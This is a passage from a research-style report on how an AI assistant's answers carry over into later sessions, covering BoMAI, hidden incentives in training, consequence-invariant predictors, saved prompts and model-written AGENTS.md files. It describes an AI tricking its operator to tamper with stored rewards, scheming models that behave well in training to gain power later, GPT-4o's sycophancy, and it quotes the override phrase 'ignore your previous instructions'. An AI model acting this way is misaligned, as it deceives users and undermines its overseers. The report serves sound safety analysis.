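*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) turns this idea into a design for an AI called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it learns to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room and prints text on a screen for a human operator, who types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

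BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Gaining money or influence outside the room therefore couldn't increase the reward BoMAI maximizes.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. During an episode, BoMAI's actions affect the room, which includes the operator, and the room determines the rewards. The room and the outside world can affect each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return. An action in episode 1 can therefore affect rewards along two paths:

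action in episode 1 → room → reward in episode 1

action in episode 1 → room → outside world → room → reward in episode 2

The longer path is a user-carried channel, because the operator may go home believing something BoMAI wrote and come back to ask about it. The design leaves this path open, but when BoMAI chooses its actions in episode 1, it ignores the reward this path leads to in later episodes.

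BoMAI also keeps a complete record of earlier episodes and uses it to predict what will happen in the current one. It could pick up an old discussion where the operator left off, but it would have had no reason to prepare for that during the earlier episode. Cohen and colleagues even rely on the operator's memory to correct mistakes. If BoMAI gives a convincing but faulty solution, people outside can find the fault, return better informed and ask for the best argument against the next proposal.

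The diagram describes the real world, but BoMAI acts on a model of the world that it has to learn. Its rewards are stored in a computer's memory, and a capable system might consider tricking the operator, who would then leave and start a process that alters the stored numbers. If nobody has ever tampered with them, past experience can't show whether this would work. To address this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favor models that use little memory during an episode, since a model that also tracks the outside world should need more. They prove that if this assumption holds, a strong enough penalty on memory makes it almost certain that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models.

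*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) offers preliminary evidence for the assumption. The most memory-efficient of the better-than-average agents on a public leaderboard tended to use more memory in larger environments. BoMAI itself needs far too much computation to run.

An assistant's user can act in the outside world during a conversation. The treasurer can set up the database, email the committee and look things up while the chat is still open, and can return to the same chat a month later. Because the user isn't isolated, the protection has to come from the way training assigns rewards.

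### Testing whether short-sighted training is enough

BoMAI ignores later episodes because its designers wrote that into the calculation it uses to choose actions. An assistant gets its behavior from training instead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested, using very simple learners, whether training on immediate rewards reliably produces a system that disregards later ones.

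Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behavior causes. An assistant causes it whenever an answer changes what its users ask next. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision-warning system helps drivers avoid crashes and so changes its later inputs.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would improve the system's score. They call it revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. For example, if a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some readers are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the less predictable readers is present. The incentive stays hidden if the training method doesn't account for how recommendations change the readership.

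To find out which training methods hide such an incentive, the researchers built what they call unit tests, tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. One is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
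|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 1/2 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. Suppose the learner cooperated last time and has two rounds to play:

- Defect, then defect: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0
- Defect, then cooperate: 1/2 − 1 = −1/2
- Cooperate, then defect: 0 + 1/2 = 1/2
- Cooperate, then cooperate: 0 + 0 = 0

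Cooperating in the first round raises the total by 1/2, whatever the learner does in the second. An assistant would cooperate in this sense by giving an answer that users like slightly less today but that leaves them with an easier question tomorrow. The test is meant to pick out learners that consider only the current round, so a learner passes only if it defects.

The basic learner used a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only the current round's reward, and the learner almost always passed.

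They then added an outer loop of selection called population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and every so often the procedure replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on immediate rewards.

The procedure ranks learners by their reward in the last round before selection. In that round, a steady cooperator gets 0 because it also cooperated the round before, while a steady defector gets −1/2, so selection copies the cooperator. The inner training still pushes every learner toward defecting, but selection compares rewards that reflect each learner's own earlier choices.

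The effect doesn't depend on one kind of selection. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that added up rewards over several rounds, cooperation appeared again, but it disappeared when the outer loop counted only one round. Population-based training, by contrast, could produce cooperation even when it selected after every round. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to get better rewards.

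The same correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Q-learning, in the version they used, keeps an average of the rewards for each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would correctly defect. But if the learner mostly repeats its last action, the usual reward is 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting, so cooperating can look at least as good.

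In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning ended up cooperating most of the time, and these failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. The researchers had started the learner with an invented memory of defecting twice and getting a bad reward, and had set its first round to follow a cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

### Rotating the learners

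Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place, and gains no advantage over its competitors. In the unit tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the basic learner's level, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where cooperation still reached up to 20 percent.

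The remedy failed in a simulation closer to a commercial product. A recommender offered ten types of article to ten types of reader and was trained only to predict which article a reader would choose. The simulation assumed that readers become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and that readers who like what they see use the service more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted readers' interests faster and further and changed the mix of readers faster. It caused more shift than ordinary training only once accuracy passed about 60 percent, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the incentive.

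Rotation had no significant effect on this shift. Krueger and colleagues think it was poorly suited because the copies of the environment diverged, and the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another. Real users differ from the start, so rotation may not work well for assistants.

The learners in the dilemma had at most a handful of adjustable numbers, while a language model has billions. The tests therefore show which training procedures contain an incentive to affect the future, but not how strongly an assistant would respond to one.

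### The episode that training rewards

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, uses these results to separate two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural unit that designers choose to call an episode, such as a chess game or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively pressures the model to care about results. If training runs from January to the end of June, it can't penalize a model for ignoring what happens in August, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter.

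Training can reward an assistant for how one conversation affects the next, even if each conversation is called an episode. Carlsmith gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the designers keep the agent that does best in the final game. Each game looks like a separate episode, but an agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last one has an advantage.

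Carlsmith nonetheless thinks reinforcement learning can keep the incentive within a short episode, and perhaps does so by default. A simple policy gradient strengthens actions that did well given the episode's starting point, but not the earlier behavior that led to a good starting point. He calls his understanding of this hazy and recommends checking each training process in detail. He also suspects that outer loops often exert much weaker pressure than direct training.

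People can also reward an effect before it happens. If a reviewer scores Monday's answer by guessing whether it will bring the treasurer back on Friday, training can favor answers that bring users back. Carlsmith doesn't count this as lengthening the incentivized episode, because he defines the episode by consequences that actually occur, but the effect on an assistant could be much the same.

### Consequence-invariant training

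*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for training a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. The training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the training score, the updates or the choice of final model may favor a predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. The rule covers predicted consequences as well as real ones, so it would also forbid the reviewer's guess about Friday.

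The rule also forbids developers from comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, and choosing the one that made the fewest errors after deployment, even though this looks like ordinary quality control. Suppose two checkpoints forecast attendance at the treasurer's club meetings. One forecasts an almost empty room, members read the forecast and stay home, and the forecast proves accurate. Choosing by measured error would then favor that checkpoint because its forecast kept members away. This is Krueger and colleagues' outer loop with a person doing the selecting. Bengio and colleagues instead require developers to choose by fit to the original data, though developers can add observations made after deployment to the data for a later training run.

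They also give the rule a mathematical form. Take all the ways of relabeling possible futures that leave the past alone and don't change how probable anything was at the outset. If Q is a predictor, J is the score that training minimizes and σ is one of these relabelings, the training score must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

A score that preferred one of two equally likely futures would change when the two swapped places, so it would break the rule.

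One example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where forecasting "up" makes "up" more likely. Swapping up and down leaves the situation equally probable. A predictor that respects this symmetry has to treat +5 and −5 alike, so it can't pull the number toward +5 from both sides. It could still pull the number toward 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, and it isn't obvious how many apply to something like a user's opinions.

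Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that a capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that learning this would require a signal from the world after deployment, which the rule removes. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without any pressure to bring them about. As a further safeguard, the predictor is stateless, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many queries.

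Another objection is that training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their reply is that serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible predictors, and that training has no reason to seek them out. They express this as a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of the training score before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't measure either.

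A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, so there seems to be no single right answer. In their design, the predictor treats releasing a forecast as an action and estimates its effects. If several forecasts would each come true once released, separate software chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

The proposal is a design with a partly formal safety argument, and it includes no trained system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical version of the rule is hard to verify from a model's behavior. An auditor could more easily check a company's training records for rewards and selection rules that depend on what happened after deployment.

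### Which practices would reward an assistant for carry-over

Companies commonly train assistants on people's judgments of their replies, which Bengio and colleagues describe as rewarding outputs for their effects on the people judging them. If a reviewer judges each reply on its own and straight away, the reward ends with that reply and carry-over earns nothing. Several practices would change this:

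- Rewards that span sessions. Friday's rating counts toward the score of Monday's answer to the same user.
- Selection on retention. The company keeps whichever version of the assistant brings more users back.
- Selection on average ratings when each user stays with one version. No single rating looks beyond its own session, but a version benefits from whatever it did to its users earlier.

Suppose a company compares versions A and B of an assistant by the share of replies that users rate positively, and each user has two sessions. Version A gets 80 percent in both. Version B ends its answers by urging users to save a prompt for next time. This annoys some users, so B gets 78 percent in the first session, but the saved prompt raises its score to 90 percent in the second.

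If each user stays with one version, A averages 80 percent and B averages 84, so the company releases B. If the company instead picks a version at random for every session, half of each version's second sessions follow a first session with B, so both versions get 85 percent in second sessions. Overall, A averages 82.5 percent and B averages 81.5, so the company releases A.

Randomly assigning a version to each session applies context swapping to a product test. It stops working if only version B can make good use of the prompts B wrote. It also doesn't help with retention, because the company can still attribute a user's return to the version that served the previous session. Random assignment is sometimes undesirable, as in this example, where the saved prompts help people but the test leads the company to reject the version that offers them.

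A single test between two versions of a model applies little selection pressure, because choosing one supplies at most one bit. A reward in training can shape a model through a very large number of small updates.

The best-documented recent case concerns ratings within sessions. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's explanation as quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* concludes that the company's changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. Before the release, tests comparing versions had suggested that users liked the new one. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of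 thumbs-up data risky.

This shows that OpenAI used ratings as a reward and consulted user tests before a release, but it isn't evidence that the company rewarded answers for their effects on later sessions. To establish that for any company, an outsider would need to know whether later ratings count toward the reward for earlier answers, how long users stay with one version during a test, and whether their return counts in that version's favor.

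*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement from OpenAI that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The natural remedy is to follow users for longer, but rewarding long-term satisfaction would extend the incentivized episode across many sessions. A strict reading of consequence-invariance would even stop a company from rejecting a checkpoint on the grounds that its test users had become more dependent on it over several months. Bengio and colleagues leave decisions about harm to a separate guardrail that checks each output before release, so the guardrail would have to predict slow effects on users one answer at a time.

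### Harm without a reward

An answer can do lasting damage even if training never rewarded the damage. If the assistant gives the treasurer bad advice about backups, the club may lose its records a year later. Krueger and colleagues make the general point that removing an incentive for a behavior doesn't prohibit it, and it may still happen incidentally. In their simulation, readers' interests shifted under ordinary training too, because the recommender's choices affected readers whether or not anything rewarded the effect.

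Rewards within a session can also have side effects outside it. Suppose training favors agreement because people rate it highly right away. A user who hears on Monday that their business plan is excellent may still believe it on Friday and ask only how to raise money for it. Limiting rewards to one session wouldn't prevent this, because the belief helped the assistant get a high rating on Monday and lasted until Friday without any further reward.

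A defender can reply that accidents differ from steering. Without a reward for later effects, the assistant's mistakes shouldn't add up to a plan, and people can correct them as they would errors in a reference book. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that vary from one conversation to the next, but a weaker one for a consistent bias, because millions of people get answers from the same weights and can all be pushed the same way. Bengio and colleagues deliberately exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety argument, along with deliberate misuse by people.

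Krueger and colleagues would not want to block every change in what people think, since some changes come from good arguments and evidence. Removing an assistant's incentive to change its users' preferences still allows those changes, while rewarding it for keeping their preferences fixed would not. This is an advantage of managing incentives, but it means someone still has to judge which of the remaining effects are harmful.

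Training can also produce goals that it never directly rewarded. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes that ends up with the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. An assistant with such a long-term goal could have a reason to pass information to later sessions through its users, even if its reward in training had never depended on a later session. How much it could achieve this way would depend partly on how much of what it writes reaches those sessions.

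## How often people bring back earlier answers and saved prompts

There is no good estimate of how often people paste an assistant's earlier answer into a new session. Chat logs show people pasting large amounts of text, but they don't record where it came from. The evidence on saved prompts is better. It suggests that only a minority of people reuse them regularly, although people often make requests similar to their earlier ones.

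### People who expect a memory and people who paste

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* drew on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between OpenAI's models and anonymous users, who got free access through a website in return for sharing their transcripts. The site had no accounts or memory, so users who wanted something from an earlier session had to supply it themselves.

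The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code for eight kinds of mistaken expectation, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Of the 754 they kept, 450 contained at least one such expectation, but only eight involved a user who expected the model to remember another session. One of these users asked the model to remind them of the instructions they had given it earlier. Another said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the model replied as if it remembered, asking whether they wanted to continue.

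The count leaves out people who knew that the model wouldn't remember. For example, the study's coding rules exclude a user who wrote "You said yesterday" and then pasted in the relevant parts of the old transcript. These users carry information between sessions most deliberately, but the study doesn't report how many conversations it excluded for this reason, so it can't show how common the practice is.

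### Pasted text of unknown origin

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection of a million conversations, for opening messages that combined a request with a block of pasted text. They found 20,348 likely cases. Two people checked a random 100 of these, and one accepted 94 and the other 93.

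Dividing 20,348 by the number of conversations wouldn't give a rate of pasting, because the researchers didn't design the screen to find every case. It would be an even worse measure of reingestion, because a pasted email could have come from a colleague, another company's assistant or the same model a week earlier, and the logs don't record which.

In a laboratory trip-planning task, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on the assistant usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking a whole paragraph. People who relied on it less did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterward. Both groups were pasting into their own work rather than a new session, but if the same pattern holds between sessions, the answers users bring back with the fewest changes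 will be the ones they have checked least.

### Repeated prompts and shared collections

*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals, more than 90 percent of whom used language models daily or weekly. Only 11 percent reused prompts regularly, and 46 percent never did. The sample was small and was recruited through professional networks and LinkedIn. Software professionals have recurring tasks and an obvious reason to save prompts, so regular reuse may be rarer still among the general public.

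An older study, which counted similar requests instead of saved prompts, found much more repetition. For *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, and had a program on each person's computer compare that person's queries. Across more than 27,000 queries, an average of 31 percent closely resembled something the same person had asked before.

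The two results are compatible. The program matched queries by meaning, so it could count a reworded question as a repeat even if the user had no saved prompt. Participants shared only their totals, so the researchers couldn't tell requests repeated in a new session from retries in the same one. They also left out queries longer than 256 tokens, which would exclude most long pastes.

People also get prompts from each other, so what one person learned from an assistant's answers can affect a stranger's session. One of the 20 people interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) described seeing posts all over social media like "if you want this, give ChatGPT this prompt". *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) found that prompt collections on GitHub, a site for sharing code, contained a median of 20 prompts each. That figure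 counts published prompts and doesn't show how many of them anyone uses.

### How answers decide which prompts survive

A prompt library can carry information from past sessions even if the user wrote every word in it, because the assistant's answers influence which prompts the user keeps.

In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users. They set aside 309 that were too short or had little content, marked the reusable preferences in the rest and interviewed the users. Participants thought a prompt was worth keeping only if it consistently gave good results. One said of a prompt that performs poorly, "I don't think it's something that should be saved", and would reword it even if it expressed what they wanted. Another, who wanted presentations that newcomers could follow, refined the request to "storytelling expression for academic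 settings" and used that wording from then on.

Suppose the treasurer writes eight versions of a request for a membership report, tries each one once and saves the version that gets the best answer. The saved prompt is one of eight, so it can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the answers, even though it contains none of the assistant's wording. It also passes the test for carry-over, because if an experimenter had replaced the best answer with a poor one, the treasurer would have saved a different prompt and later sessions would have gone differently.

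A single answer matters less when the user is stricter about which prompts to save. Suppose one prompt gets a good answer 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent. A user who tries each prompt once and saves it if it works has a 60 percent chance of saving the weaker one. If the user instead requires three good answers in a row, that chance falls to about 22 percent, while the stronger prompt still has a 73 percent chance of being saved. A strict user's library therefore mostly reflects what the model reliably does well, with fewer lucky results than a lenient user's. Many users may be lenient, since 68 percent of Villamizar and colleagues' respondents stopped refining a prompt when the output was "good-enough".

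This kind of selection doesn't fit neatly into any of the three views. The person chooses, as the first view holds, but bases the choice on the assistant's answers. The second view requires output to be reingested, but this selection can happen without any output returning. It also doesn't require a training reward for later sessions.

### When software does the saving

Wan and colleagues built software, also called Promptile, that follows a similar rule. It extracts fragments, such as a preferred format or tone, from a user's chat history and looks for those that worked or that the user refined over time. When the user begins a new prompt, it suggests fragments that fit. If the user often rejects a fragment, the software becomes less likely to suggest it in similar situations.

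Nine participants judged Promptile right about 91 percent of the time on whether a prompt contained a reusable preference. In a second test, 16 students each read one academic paper with Promptile and another with ordinary ChatGPT, its memory switched on. They typed an average of 51 characters per task with Promptile and 92 without it. They reused an average of 4.85 fragments, deleted 1.24 and reworded 0.32, so they left most of the reused wording unchanged.

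This shows what people accept when reuse takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show how often they reuse prompts unaided. The paper's introduction describes an evaluation on WildChat histories, which would have been closer to ordinary use, but the paper gives no figures from it.

### Why logs miss returning text

If someone pastes an answer from ChatGPT into Claude, OpenAI's log contains the original and Anthropic's contains the copy, but neither company can match the two. Similarly, WildChat records the prompts a model wrote for the image generator Midjourney, but not whether anyone used them. The prompt asking for these is one of the most common in WildChat, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found it in 145,547 conversations.

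Rewording also hides the source of a text from a search for exact copies. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) recorded little direct copying from the assistant while people wrote essays, but between 64 and 94 percent of participants with access to it, depending on the condition, wrote text that overlapped with its answers. Some overlap is inevitable when both write about the same topic, so these figures don't measure influence precisely.

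Researchers often delete repeated prompts before they analyze a log. Out of 953 conversations, *User Misconceptions* removed 29 whose user messages exactly matched those in another conversation, and 47 more that had nearly the same opening and came from the same IP address. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. If someone used one saved prompt every week, that rule would discard every use after the fifth. Both choices make sense for studying variety, but they remove the evidence needed to study saved prompts.

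Products could record more about how text enters a message. Panthi and colleagues report that since September 2026, the VS Code chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has marked longer pastes so that the model can tell them from typed text. The mark doesn't show where the user got the pasted text. Dictated messages and messages from other software have no such mark.

### Why logs also count too much

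Automated requests can make prompt reuse look far more common than it is. Hicke and Tomlinson defined a template as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. They searched WildChat-4.8M, a later release with about 3.2 million public conversations, and found 774 templates, which accounted for 39 percent of the data. The most common template appeared in 200,698 conversations and set up a chatbot for a gaming group.

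Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in sudden bursts after September 2024, which suggests that programs sent them. Somebody presumably wrote and tested each template, perhaps keeping the version that worked best, so a template may well be a saved prompt. But 200,698 uses by a program don't show how often a person decided to bring it back.

The amount of repetition left in a chat dataset depends heavily on the filter. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) started with 3,199,860 conversations from WildChat-4.8M and kept 225,212 after removing duplicates, templates, conversations from an earlier release and other unsuitable material. The same process cut LMSYS-Chat-1M from 1,000,000 conversations to 415,087.

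Even when no program is sending the prompts, two identical prompts may come from different people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and suggested that some were common questions. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so classmates who send the same prompt from one network can look like a single person reusing a saved prompt, and someone who moves between home and work can look like two people.

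### What survives each kind of return

| What the user brings back | What survives | What is usually lost | What a text search can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full answer | Its wording, reasoning and mistakes | The question and the rest of the session | The copy, if the log also has the original |
| An edited answer | Most of the advice | Which words came from the model | The unchanged passages |
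| A summary | The main conclusion | Reasons, doubts and timing | Perhaps a few distinctive terms |
| A template | The task and the preferred format | The content of earlier answers | Repeated wording, but not the answers that made it worth keeping |

Even when a user pastes a text in full, a model can confuse it with what the user types around it. Panthi and colleagues asked 20 models to edit a pasted text that had an unrelated comment on the line below. Individual models worked the comment into the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 19 percent. In one case, "I barely slept last night" became part of a revised technical question. A blank line before the comment didn't help, but explicit markers around the pasted text cut Opus's rate to 2 percent. If the user saves the edited text and pastes it into another session, the comment comes back as part of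 the document.

Editing tends to remove exact wording before it removes the advice. Salem and colleagues point out that the text users bring back is often partial, out of date, summarized or translated. Software can easily strip out a signal made of invisible characters. A signal built into the meaning or structure of the text is more likely to survive a paraphrase, but is harder for a model to produce reliably.

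Summaries can also change what a statement implies. Panthi and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which software that turned users' statements into stored notes often dropped signs that an activity was ongoing. "We're moving the membership list to a database" might become "The club uses a database", and the assistant could then skip the advice on moving the records in a later session. That work concerned product memory, but a summary that the treasurer saves could have the same fault.

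A template keeps the least content but may affect the most sessions, because the user can reuse it whenever the task recurs. A pasted answer affects another session only if the user has a reason to paste it again.

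## What happens when an assistant writes its own standing instructions

Once installed, standing instructions affect every session, whereas a saved prompt affects only the sessions in which the user picks it. The user may also have asked the assistant to write them. The treasurer could end a long session about the membership list by typing "Write custom instructions so I don't have to explain all this again". The assistant drafts a paragraph, and the treasurer reads it and pastes it into the settings. The paragraph then affects all later chats, including those that have nothing to do with the club.

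Programmers do the same with coding agents, which is where researchers have measured the effects. A coding agent is software that lets a language model read a project's files, change them and run commands. Most agents start each session by loading a file of instructions called AGENTS.md from the project's folder, though Anthropic's Claude Code uses the name CLAUDE.md. As dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, a command usually called /init has the agent write the first version. In OpenAI's Codex, the command prompts the agent to inspect the project and summarize its structure, build and test commands, and coding conventions. The developer can then commit the file (save it in the project's shared history) so that colleagues' sessions load it too.

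*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that people write some of these files, but agents commonly generate them. Most of the content is practical. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) examined 253 CLAUDE.md files and found build and run commands in 77 percent of them and architecture descriptions in 65 percent. About 15 percent gave the agent a role, such as reviewer, which is a small step toward a persona prompt (a saved text meant to make a model take up a particular character again).

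### Moving memories from one assistant to another

People who switch assistants can bring along a description of themselves written by the old one. New Claude users can get this description by pasting Anthropic's export prompt into their old assistant. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the prompt also asks for the user's instructions on how to respond, with their own words kept "verbatim where possible". Once the user pastes the reply into Claude's settings, Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review. Anthropic warns that the feature is experimental and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. A user leaving Claude can ask it to write out its memories word for word and take the text elsewhere.

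The steps for Gemini are nearly the same, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, although in April 2026 the feature wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The request is worded differently. The blog post *Gemini introduces import memory and chats feature* reproduces the start of Google's prompt, in which the user asks the old assistant to "sum up what you know about me". A summary depends more on the old assistant's judgment than a list of entries does. Google also lets users upload their full chat history as a file, which avoids the summary.

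Even when a user asks for exact words, the assistant generates a new reply instead of copying the stored data. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests running the prompt in ChatGPT's Thinking mode to get a more thorough summary, so the result depends partly on which model writes it. If the old assistant once guessed that the user dislikes detail, that guess can appear in the same list and format as things the user said.

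Product memory can keep the user's words without the assistant's. In September 2025 Willison shared an analysis by Shlok Khemani, who found that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations contained the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Exporting memory to another provider can add the assistant's wording back. The user carries the exported text only once, because the new provider then stores it as product memory.

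### Why this route is unusually strong

Users usually paste an answer with a request, such as to translate it or find its flaws, and the model treats it as material to work on. Standing instructions tell the model how to behave. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how coding agents present standing instructions differently from code. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message at the start of the session, with a preamble stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex puts AGENTS.md in a similar message without the emphatic wording. The model sees the project's code only after the agent opens a file, and the code arrives as tool output.

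Developers train models to give instructions from the provider and the user priority over text that tools return, to keep a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" from taking control of an agent. Because of the same training, a model's own draft gains authority when a user saves it as a standing instruction. The draft had no effect on later sessions when it was only a reply, but now it takes priority over much of what the model reads while it works.

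Repetition lets one output affect more sessions, but it doesn't raise the limit on how much information the draft can carry.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how strongly a configuration file steers an agent, using an instruction that no agent would follow by accident. A CLAUDE.md file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With the standard version of the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7 percent of functions.

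Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference to compliance, and neither did moving the instruction within it or adding a second file that contradicted it. The task mattered much more, with compliance at 84 percent when the agent built a simple button and 45 percent when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6 percent for each further function. Because McMillan wrote the instruction himself, the experiment shows how much influence a standing instruction can have but doesn't show what models choose to put in one.

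### Whether the steering improves the work

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring carry-over through a model-written file. Agents did the same programming tasks with no instruction file, with a file the agent had written using its recommended setup command and, where one existed, with the file the project's developers had committed. An agent succeeded if its changes passed all the tests for the task.

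The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had developer-written instruction files. The researchers built the other benchmark, CTXBench, from 138 tasks in 12 less-known projects that had such files.

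| Benchmark and file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B | Average steps | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 34.4 | n/a |
| SWE-bench Lite, model-written | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 36.8 | +20% |
| CTXBench, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 31.2 | n/a |
| CTXBench, model-written | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 35.2 | +23% |
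| CTXBench, developer-written | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 34.6 | up to +19% |

Model-written files lowered the average success rate by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on CTXBench, and chance could easily explain both differences. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points, which could also be chance. But the success rate was about four points higher with developer-written files than with model-written ones, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The increases in steps and cost were statistically clear.

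The files did change the agents' behavior. Agents with a file ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap must reflect the projects, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBench fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success.

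Gloaguen and colleagues think the model-written files added little because they mostly repeated the project's existing documentation. To test this, they deleted that documentation after the agents had written their files and reran CTXBench without Claude Code. The model-written files then raised success by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files. So a draft can help in later sessions if it contains information the assistant couldn't easily find elsewhere. Having a stronger model write the file doesn't seem to be enough, since files by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 helped the two weaker models slightly on one benchmark and hurt them slightly on the other.

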